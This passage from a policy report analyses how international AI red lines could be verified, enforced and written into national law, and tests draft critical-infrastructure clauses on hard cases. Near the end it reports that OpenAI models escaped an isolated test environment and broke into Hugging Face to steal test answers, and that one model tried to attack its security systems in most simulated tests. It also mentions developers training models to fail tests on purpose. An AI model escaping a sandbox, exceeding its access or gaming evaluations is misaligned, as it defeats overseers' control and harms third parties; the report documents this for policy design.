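Sales records provide another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may well do better, since the satellite result comes from a single study of public images.

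Some activities are too small for any of these methods to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. A limit on recursive self-improvement could still be enforced against the larger experiments that show whether an idea works at scale, but the early research would be almost impossible to detect, as would one person running a stolen model on a few chips.

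### Whistleblowers and spies

Staff can reveal what satellites and meters miss. The published contributor lists for three well-known models range from 287 names for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and any of those people might report a breach. Baker and colleagues' other three layers rely on staff through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. These layers need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon.

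Rewards can make whistleblowing more attractive. American law gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money the government collects, and Scher notes that these rewards have totalled more than $2 billion since 2010. On a €700 million fine, the reward would be €70 million to €210 million. Someone who exposes a secret government project faces prison, and there is no fine from which to pay a reward, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well.

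It is hard to say how reliable these methods are. A violator can use a small, loyal team, and the team can be even smaller if AI does more of the research. Interviews reveal a violation only if some of the people involved lie badly. Intelligence agencies can make serious mistakes, as they did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and they often can't publish their evidence without exposing a source.

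*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, assumes that the largest powers will trust their own agencies most, so the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, using shared declarations and inspection results. The draft borrows the ABM Treaty's rule against interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation.

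### Why some technologies resist inspection

A state may refuse even an inspection method that works, because inspection can expose unrelated secrets. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined how this problem varies between dual-use technologies, meaning those with both military and civilian uses. They considered how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

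Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They counted some technologies more than once because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases. For each case, they used histories and government records to find out whether states reached an agreement and what obstacles they faced.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
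|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Agreements with few or restricted inspections (warships) |
| Military version hard to recognise | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Agreements nearly always fail (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

Rockets and satellites are their best evidence because each moved from one group to another. A 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers failed partly because the Soviets launched missiles and spacecraft from similar sites and refused the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in silos and space rockets looked different from them. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

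Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. The Soviets wanted to restrict the American space shuttle, and the Americans feared what inspectors would learn from American satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies for which agreements nearly always fail. Military and civilian models can share code. So many products and weapons will use AI that inspecting one could expose many others. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, since outsiders can sometimes see what a system did without inspecting it. They admit that this means responding after the damage is done.

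This is a strong warning, but AI was not one of their cases, and they expect it to join a group of only five. The same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. Worsening relations between the superpowers may explain some of the failures in space, though the two countries signed a missile treaty in 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress.

"AI" may also be too broad a category. Frontier training happens in a fairly small number of huge data centres, so it resembles nuclear technology more than ordinary software does. The comparison is imperfect because those data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armies. Confidential testing could matter a great deal here because inspectors would learn little beyond whether a model broke a rule.

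### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the one treaty in Vaynman and Volpe's most difficult group. It bans developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This resembles the purpose test for chemical weapons, but the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

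The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. From the early 1970s, it expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did medical work. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show whether a fermenter held a vaccine or a weapon. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible for years.

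The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts continued to deny that it existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Inspections from the start might have made it harder to hide, but the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors would also have needed informants and the right to take samples.

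Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the system would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of biotechnology companies and defence laboratories, a problem very close to the one Vaynman and Volpe describe. Members set up a new working group in 2022 with verification among its topics. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August 2026 session adopted only a procedural report, and the main draft was still being revised. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on 7 December Guterres told the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance.

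Guterres also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. He may be right, but armies may also have avoided biological weapons because they are hard to control in battle. A ban on using AI to make weapons, with no right of inspection, would have the same moral force, but compliance would be just as hard to check.

### Who can punish a breach

Inspectors who find a breach usually can't stop it themselves. Within a country, a regulator or court can fine a company, seize its chips or prosecute its managers. For a capability limit, the most useful power is to halt a release, because a fine can't recall weights that are already public. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

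When a company breaks an international rule, its own government is normally responsible for punishing it. Other states then have to judge whether that government was careless or complicit. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report breaches they discover. If inspectors later found a large forbidden training run that a government had never reported, the failure to report would be evidence of carelessness or complicity.

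No regulator can fine a powerful state. In the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Other governments could still impose sanctions, stop selling chips or withhold shared benefits. They could also hack or bomb the data centre involved, at the risk of war.

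States have traditionally responded to a broken arms treaty by no longer complying themselves. This can deter a state that fears its rival's missiles. It makes less sense if the forbidden system could escape everyone's control, because the response would create another such system.

Some researchers want governments to hold keys to each other's AI data centres, so that any of them could stop a violator's chips by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, and that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other a switch that could disable much of their economies. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of technical controls, which reduces the risk of abuse but lets a violator's ally block action.

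Most cases will start with ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use. Baker and colleagues list responses that governments could use before full sanctions, such as a request for an explanation, a focused inspection, a temporary shutdown of one cluster or a partial penalty. A treaty could set deadlines for these steps, for instance seven days to explain and another seven to admit inspectors. It could also make refusal itself a breach, so that a state could not escape a penalty by hiding the evidence.

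## Carrying a red line into national law

To turn an international red line into law that courts can apply to companies and individuals, a state has to decide how the treaty takes effect, who enforces it, exactly which acts are crimes and how far the law applies abroad.

In the Netherlands, courts can apply a sufficiently clear treaty provision directly. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only once Parliament legislates. Even where treaties apply directly, prosecutors normally need a statute, because a treaty rarely sets prison terms. Legislators can often ban a use with a short amendment to an existing criminal statute, but they usually need a new law to limit a capability.

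The state then needs a competent regulator. Police and prosecutors can enforce many use bans, and the authorities that already supervise hospitals or power stations can also enforce limits on AI in those settings. Enforcing a capability limit requires people who can test a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings.

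Most legal systems also require a criminal law to be clear in advance about what it forbids. A phrase such as "substantially increase the ability of actors" might be acceptable in a licence, where a regulator can explain it, but it is a poor basis for a prison sentence. Since a developer can break a capability limit by accident, the offence should cover conduct the developer controls, such as refusing a test, hiding its result or continuing to train a model after it has failed one.

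A national law is hardest to enforce against foreign firms that do no business in the country. The EU's AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world that supply systems in the EU, and some providers whose systems produce output used there. But a European regulator has little power over a foreign developer that sells nothing in Europe and keeps its model in-house. Limits on deployment settings have a different weakness, because a company can often switch off a feature in one country and keep selling it everywhere else.

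### How many states finish the job

Carrying a treaty's prohibitions into national law can be slow, as it has been for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies under its authority from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to extend its criminal law to its own citizens abroad. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists seven "initial measures" that every member should have in its law, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on chemicals and the creation of a national authority.

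The latest official count is from 5 March 2026, almost 29 years after the treaty entered into force. The OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of 193 members had legislation covering all the initial measures and 36 had legislation covering some. The other 26 had no such legislation or had sent no information.

The total was 128 in the OPCW (2024) report and 130 in July 2025. At a rate of three more states about every 19 months, the remaining 62 would take over 30 years. These figures come from governments' own reports, and when a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation answered the 2025 request.

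A few governments told the OPCW that staff turnover, understaffing and a lack of technical expertise made it hard even to assess and report their progress. All but one of the 193 members have named a national authority, which is much easier than getting a bill through parliament. Some countries can't copy all the treaty's definitions because of how they draft laws, for example when the offence has to fit into a general penal code. The OPCW reviews draft bills and invites legislators to its headquarters. Three members of the Marshall Islands' parliament visited in July 2025, and the country adopted its law that September.

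The three forms of red line need different numbers of countries to write them into national law. A capability limit on frontier models could achieve a lot if the few countries that host their developers, above all the United States and China, enforced it. A use ban needs good law wherever users live, so 26 gaps in that law would matter more than they would for a capability limit.

### *Bond v. United States*

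A state's courts can also refuse to apply an offence as written, even if the state legislated promptly and copied the treaty's words. The best-known example is the US Supreme Court's June 2014 decision in *Bond v. United States*.

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her own husband was the father. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought potassium dichromate, a photo-printing chemical, on Amazon. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash.

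Over about seven months, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. She complained repeatedly to the local police, who took no action. When she found powder on her mailbox, they told her to call the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

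Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. The chemical weapon charges came from a 1998 statute Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, which covered any toxic chemical unless someone held it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose, and revenge did not qualify. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

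She argued that the Constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the states. An appeals court first held that she had no right to raise the point, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011. The appeals court then rejected her argument, and the case returned to the Supreme Court.

All nine justices voted to overturn the chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that if Congress wants a federal law to cover purely local crimes, it must say so clearly, and he found that the copied definition did not. He wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Several Pennsylvania laws probably covered the assault.

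The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to apply it to her. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that the majority had turned a broad law into one that was "broad and unintelligible". After the ruling, a court had to consider which chemical someone used and in what circumstances, and Scalia doubted that this gave people fair notice of what was a crime. The majority avoided the constitutional question of how far a treaty can extend Congress's powers.

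### What *Bond* means for an AI offence

Suppose a legislature copied this structure for AI: "No one may use an AI system to help make or use a toxic chemical, except for a permitted purpose." If Bond had asked a chatbot which powder causes a rash, she would have committed the same offence as a terrorist asking how to make sarin. Prosecutors might show restraint, as American prosecutors nearly always had before Bond's case. Britain makes restraint more likely by requiring the attorney general's consent for prosecutions under its main chemical weapons offence. But a company needs a clearer rule to decide which questions its model may answer.

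The breadth still has value, because without it the convention would not have covered the new nerve agent used against Navalny. A legislature could keep the broad purpose test for regulatory duties, such as keeping records, checking customers or admitting inspectors, and define the crime more narrowly. A threshold of mass casualties would be too high, since it would exclude an assassination with a Novichok. The crime could instead cover using AI to make any chemical on the treaty's strictest schedule for a forbidden purpose, or any toxic chemical with intent to kill or seriously injure. That wording would cover the Salisbury attackers but not Bond, whose conduct would be left to assault law.

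The treaty should expressly allow countries to narrow the crime, or those that do could be in breach. It should also let each country decide which level of government prosecutes. Roberts noted that the chemical convention already does this by letting each country implement it "in accordance with its constitutional processes".

### Three forms in four legal systems

Countries would fit the same red line into their existing laws. The table gives a rough judgement of how each form would fare in the EU and three countries.

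| | Capability limit | Use ban | Setting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Possible for models on the market, harder for purely internal ones | Easy to add to Article 5 | Easy, as a condition of supplying or using a product |
| United States | Needs a new federal statute, or state laws that survive federal challenge | Easy for weapons and fraud, hard for speech | Hard if it stops someone publishing weights |
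| China | Needs rules that reach research and internal systems | Easy, but officials have wide discretion | Easy for public services, through filing and security assessment |
| South Korea | Has a computation threshold to build on, but no ban | Easy to add to criminal law | Possible through the AI Basic Act and sector regulators |

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without a separate statute in each, although governments still have to name authorities to enforce it. It grew out of product safety law, so it suits rules about what a company may sell and where a customer may use the product. It largely does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act relies on fines, so if a treaty demanded prison terms, each member state would have to change its criminal law.

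In the United States, Congress could probably limit frontier developers under its power over interstate commerce, which the government had stopped relying on in *Bond*. States such as California and Texas have written their own AI laws, and the Trump administration wants federal policy to override, or pre-empt, many of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so unless Congress legislates, the courts will decide each challenge. A federal red line would override conflicting state laws, but it could weaken protection if Congress set a lax limit and barred the states from setting stricter ones.

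Free speech is the other American difficulty. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, made without any real child, partly because the ban covered material that was not obscene. The EU's new ban on systems that make child abuse material might therefore need narrower wording in the United States. Congress took a legally safer approach in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes of real people without consent but does not ban supplying the tools. A limit on open weights would face a similar challenge, since an appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech. Weights are numbers that nobody reads, so a court might well treat them differently.

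China would find it easiest to adopt a red line on deployment settings that covers services offered to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers whose services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can also order the blocking of foreign services that don't comply. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, which is the activity a capability limit most needs to cover. Chinese regulators could presumably extend the rules faster than Congress could pass a statute, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulators applied them to a favoured company.

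South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It bans no AI practice outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial to a frontier developer. Korean criminal law is much tougher. In 2024 the legislature raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes to seven years and removed the requirement to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

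Identical wording can produce opposite results in different countries. China's generative AI rules forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. If a treaty banned using AI "to manipulate large populations", a Chinese court could apply the ban to a dissident's campaign, while an American court would probably protect the same campaign as political speech. The two courts would disagree much less about a ban on AI help with nerve agents.

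### Exemptions for defence and national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains each member state's responsibility. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption considerably. A system that scores citizens by their behaviour is exempt if an intelligence agency commissions it for national security, but the Act applies once a city's welfare office uses the same system.

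The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, included similar exemptions in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention does not cover national defence. Members need not apply it to national security, but they must still respect human rights law and their own democratic institutions. The convention sets no red lines itself but calls for each member to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Members can apply its duties to private companies directly or address the risks from those companies in some other way.

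The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year later, many parties had signed it, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but none had ratified it. Schwab and colleagues add that 11 states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. None of these were from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or continental East Asia, so China and South Korea were absent.

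A use ban that exempts states can still be a worthwhile international red line if private people and companies cause most of the harm, as with nudification apps. But exempting states would defeat most of the purpose of a ban on mass surveillance, because the most likely offender is a security service. Such a ban would regulate shops and employers while leaving the most powerful user free to decide when the benefits justify crossing the line, which contradicts the idea of a red line.

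The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, binds governments first, with only narrow exceptions for military work. States can protect military secrets during inspections, but they are not exempt from the ban. An AI treaty could likewise limit what inspectors see while forbidding every government the same act. A military exemption would be especially dangerous for capability limits, because a developer could move a forbidden training run into a defence programme and produce the same model.

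### Do capability limits travel best?

A count of operations means the same in Seoul as in Brussels, but the work a regulator has to do before and after the count is less uniform across countries. This weakens an argument that supporters of capability limits can make, which is that these red lines are the easiest to adopt everywhere because they are technical. Supporters can say that a count or a laboratory test has the same meaning in every country, whereas the meaning of "manipulation" or "significant harm" depends on a country's courts and politics.

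Suppose two countries ban any model that succeeds at more than half of an agreed set of hacking tasks. One gives the model a single attempt at each task, and it succeeds 30% of the time. The other gives it five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the model's chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, so the same model would be legal in the first country and banned in the second. Testers have to agree on the number of attempts, as well as the tools, the time allowed and whether to remove the model's refusals.

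Countries may not be testing for the same danger. Technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 told providers to test whether a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, many of them political. This measures behaviour, so a model could pass and still be capable of serious help with weapons. California's SB 53 attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis that found no direct counterpart to either in EU law. Schwab and colleagues also found that three quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI, so lawmakers would often have to define the term before setting a capability limit.

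Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle across borders than at home. An American developer might let an American agency examine a version of its model without safeguards but refuse a Chinese agency, and many smaller countries could not do the testing even with access. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

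Countries could solve part of this by accepting each other's test results, as aviation regulators often do with aircraft. This arrangement depends on trust, which can disappear quickly. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States, whose regulator had certified it. An AI treaty would need a way for one country to demand a retest, ideally by a shared laboratory.

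Technical wording makes a capability limit easy to translate, but it doesn't make the limit easy to enforce everywhere. The limit's main advantage for adoption is that only the few countries with frontier developers have to enforce it, at least while developers remain so concentrated. Bans on using AI for conduct that nearly every country already punishes, such as making chemical weapons, are probably easier to carry into national law.

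### Building on existing international law

A duty to legislate can arise without a new treaty. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

*Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, treats red lines as an application of human rights law that states have already accepted. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. On this view, governments need to define the limits and pay for monitoring, but they don't need to create new obligations. The approach also avoids the gap in the AI Act, because human rights treaties have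 no general exemption for security services.

Global Partners Digital describes human rights law as binding on companies as well as states, but the main human rights treaties bind only states. Companies are expected to respect those rights under the UN's principles on business and human rights, but the principles create no legal duty, so forbidding a firm's conduct would still require a national statute. Human rights law also allows governments to restrict privacy and free expression when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Applying that test means weighing a measure's benefits against its harms, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits. A government could accept human rights law in full and still defend a surveillance programme as proportionate.

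For weapons, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 offers a firmer basis. Since 2004 it has required every UN member, without any need for ratification, to prohibit people and groups outside government from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members must also outlaw attempts and assistance. A country that has done this properly can already prosecute someone who knowingly uses an AI model to help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and legislatures could remove any doubt by naming AI in the offence. The resolution does not restrict what a model can do or how governments use their own models. Adding such a limit would require a new resolution, which the United States, China or any other permanent member could veto.

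## One red line drafted in each form and tested on hard cases

AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure are a useful test for all three forms of red line because security agencies already face early versions of them. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, before a broader wave of attacks across Europe in November. The security firm Recorded Future suspects an Iranian state-backed group that is building AI into its operations, but it has not established that AI played any part in those attacks.

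The three clauses below are illustrations written for this report, and no government has proposed them. In each clause, "critical infrastructure" means the systems that supply electricity, water, fuel, food, transport, communications and medical care. Without the word "food", the supermarket attacks would fall outside all three.

- *Capability limit:* "No company or state may build or keep an AI system that, with the tools available to its users, can find unknown flaws in well-defended critical infrastructure and exploit them without human guidance."
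- *Use ban:* "No person, company or state may intentionally and without right use an AI system to disrupt critical infrastructure, or attempt to do so."
- *Setting limit:* "No one may run an AI system for cybersecurity work except on a licensed provider's servers and for a user whose identity the provider has checked. No one may publish a model's weights without a regulator's approval."

The capability limit adapts OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. The use ban takes the terms "intentionally" and "without right" from the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a 2001 treaty that requires its members to outlaw hacking and computer sabotage. The setting limit resembles existing programmes, described by SC Media, in which OpenAI and Anthropic vet users of their most capable hacking models.

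All three deal with attacks. Letting AI run a power grid is a separate danger, and none of the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected covers it.

### Seven hard cases

| Case | Capability limit | Use ban | Setting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's security team uses a highly capable model | Wrongly caught, because nobody may keep the model | Rightly allowed | Allowed on a provider's servers, wrongly caught on the hospital's own |
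| A model gains the ability after release through new tools | Caught only if someone tests it again | Caught if someone attacks with it | Hosted copies covered, published copies missed |
| A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Caught if someone tests it first | Missed until someone attacks | Caught, but harmless releases also have to wait for approval |
| A developer splits the ability across several models | Missed if testers examine each model alone | Caught if someone attacks | Mostly caught, since each model's security work needs a licensed server |
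| A state's own intelligence service attacks | Caught on paper, hidden in practice | Missed if national law authorises the attack | Missed, because the state can license itself |
| An agent attacks without instruction | Missed if the agent is below the threshold | Missed, because nobody intended it | Missed if the agent runs on a licensed server |
| A developer works in a state outside the treaty | Missed | Catches only attackers within members' reach | Missed, except for services offered in member states |

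The hospital needs the same kind of model as its attackers. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that CHAI, an American health AI coalition, plans playbooks for defending against these models and for using them. The use ban does not cover tests the hospital authorises on its own computers, because its permission gives the testers the right to access them.

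The setting limit carries a hidden risk for defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the July break-in with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identifies as an open-source Chinese model. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company. The setting limit would have made it illegal for Hugging Face to run that model itself.

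The agent case is difficult for a different reason. The use ban would not apply because, like some other bans, it depends on intent. In its account of the same break-in, OpenAI (2026) says it had asked its models to solve a hacking test in an isolated environment. The models found an unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap, because it makes a company liable only if a person has committed the offence.

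A capability limit can also ban the better-behaved of two models. OpenAI later built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. A limit at OpenAI's Critical level would ban Astra but allow GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated Critical. Banning Astra may still be the right choice, since it could do more damage if it did misbehave.

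The intelligence service escapes the use ban because the ban covers only acts done "without right". The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that this wording exempts anything a government does under lawful authority, including to protect national security. A state could therefore pass a law authorising its hackers to attack a neighbour's power grid and argue that it had complied.

### Attacks that need no new flaw

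The table is based on the assumption that the dangerous attacker has a very capable model, but the attackers that worried American agencies in August 2026 may not have needed one. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that hackers were using AI to write scripts against industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and machines. The scripts relied on known flaws, weak passwords and a free software library, so a limit on finding *unknown* flaws would not cover them.

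Lowering the threshold would be of limited help. Amazon's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, covers models that give material help to someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, but it counts only help with "new, high-value vulnerabilities". A threshold low enough to cover scripts that exploit old flaws would probably include most models that can program.

The use ban fits these attackers better, but it might apply too late. The agencies think the hackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. A court might not regard that as an attempt, so the ban should also cover preparation.

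### A combined clause

The draft below is also only an illustration. It states the prohibition first and, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses lists to guide inspectors, but the offence is not limited to what is listed.

1. "No person, company or state may use an AI system to disrupt critical infrastructure without its operator's permission, or prepare to do so. Whoever runs an AI system also breaks this ban if the system causes a foreseeable disruption that adequate safeguards would have prevented."
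2. "An annex lists tests of hacking ability, each with a pass mark. A developer whose system reaches a pass mark, alone or with tools and models available to its users, must apply the annex's safeguards and admit inspectors. Developers must repeat the tests every three months while a system remains in use. Members may revise the annex by a two-thirds vote."
3. "Nobody may publish the weights of a system above a pass mark. Its provider may serve only users whose identity and work it has checked, and must offer infrastructure operators that check before an emergency."

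Only the first paragraph is a red line on attacks. The second lets developers build a system that scores above a pass mark if they accept safeguards and inspection, and the third controls who can use the system.

The new wording handles several cases better. The hospital can get clearance before an attack, and it can run any model below the pass marks on its own computers. Harmless open models need no approval. After July 2026, a company whose agent breaks into a water utility during a hacking test would find it hard to call the result unforeseeable. Replacing "without right" with "without its operator's permission" also prevents a state from excusing an attack by passing a law.

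Testing models together makes it harder to split an ability across them, but the annex needs careful wording. Suppose the pass mark is 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that specialises in finding flaws solves 20% alone, one that specialises in writing attacks solves 15%, and together they solve 60%. Testing them together reveals the danger. But the same rule could catch a translation program that someone attaches to a model already scoring 58%. The annex should therefore count what each part adds to the combined score, which is 45 points for the flaw-finder, 40 for the attack-writer and perhaps nothing for the translator.

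This works if one developer makes both models. If different companies make them, both may be unaware of the combination until a customer tries it. Customers already have tools for this. Recorded Future found signs that the suspected Iranian group had set up LiteLLM, a free tool that gives access to many AI models through a single interface.

### What still fails

If a published model later gains the ability through new tools, the quarterly test might show that it has crossed the pass mark, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Three months is a long time to wait even for a hosted model. The annex could require models to score below the pass mark by some margin before publication, though this would hold back some models that would never have become dangerous.

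The wording now covers the intelligence service, but the service also remains a problem. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure (2025)* argues that a simple ban on these agents is unlikely to work because they are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to smaller powers. Inspection is also unattractive, because a secret flaw loses its value once a state reveals it to inspectors. The paper recommends both limiting the spread of these agents and investing in defence.

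States may reject the combined clause before verification becomes an issue. The laws of war sometimes allow an army to bomb a power station that supplies enemy forces. The clause would bar the same army from using AI to switch the station off, even if that killed nobody. Governments would almost certainly ask for a wartime exception, and hostile states could then argue about whether they were at war.

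A red line fails worst when the developer is outside the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have members assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent forbidden development in states that don't join. A treaty on infrastructure could also try to prevent it by denying those states chips and cloud services. If the developer still publishes its model's weights, people anywhere can download them, including in member states.

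Access checks can still do some good against hackers in non-member states. Recorded Future saw communications between computers probably linked to the Iranian group and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude. If the group depends on American models, American providers can cut it off. But a group that uses LiteLLM can switch to another model fairly easily, so the benefit depends on how good the alternatives are.

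Defenders would also still face some of their current difficulties. OpenAI admits that its extra checks can block legitimate work, including defensive security work. SC Media quotes a practitioner who still uses an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis. Clearance can also be withdrawn. The US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to selected organisations in June only after getting permission. A foreign hospital might not want its defences to depend on a US government decision.

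### The case against combining

Even without its unwritten annex, the combined clause is about six times as long as the use ban. Negotiators would have to agree on the meaning of "foreseeable", "adequate", "available" and "prepare", as well as on every test and safeguard. Delegations that oppose the red line altogether would have more provisions to object to. The use ban might be in force while the combined clause was still in committee.

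A longer text also gives companies and states more to exploit. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition that would relax a limit on AI, whatever its purpose. A pass mark would give them the same incentive. A developer could train a model to fail the annex's tests but leave it useful for attacks the tests don't cover, and a government could describe preparations for sabotage as research.

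The public message would be weaker too. "No AI attacks on power, water or hospitals" is easy to remember, and voters can recognise a breach when the power fails. Few people would protest because a company missed a quarterly test. Schelling's reasoning about simple limits supports the same conclusion.

Negotiators could answer part of this by adopting the first sentence as a treaty and putting everything else in a later protocol. That would keep the message simple and avoid delaying the ban. But governments might celebrate the ban and never finish the protocol, leaving no duty to test a model or restrict its release before an attack. The exceptions are harder to handle because some, such as permission to test one's own systems, protect the people the treaty is meant to help.

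### Questions for judging a draft

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say that a treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check and an independent body to oversee it. A draft could have all of these and still fail on the cases above. These questions should expose most of the problems:

- On what day does the breach happen, and who has committed it?
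- Would two laboratories testing the same model reach the same answer? Jackson and colleagues describe existing thresholds as largely qualitative, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.
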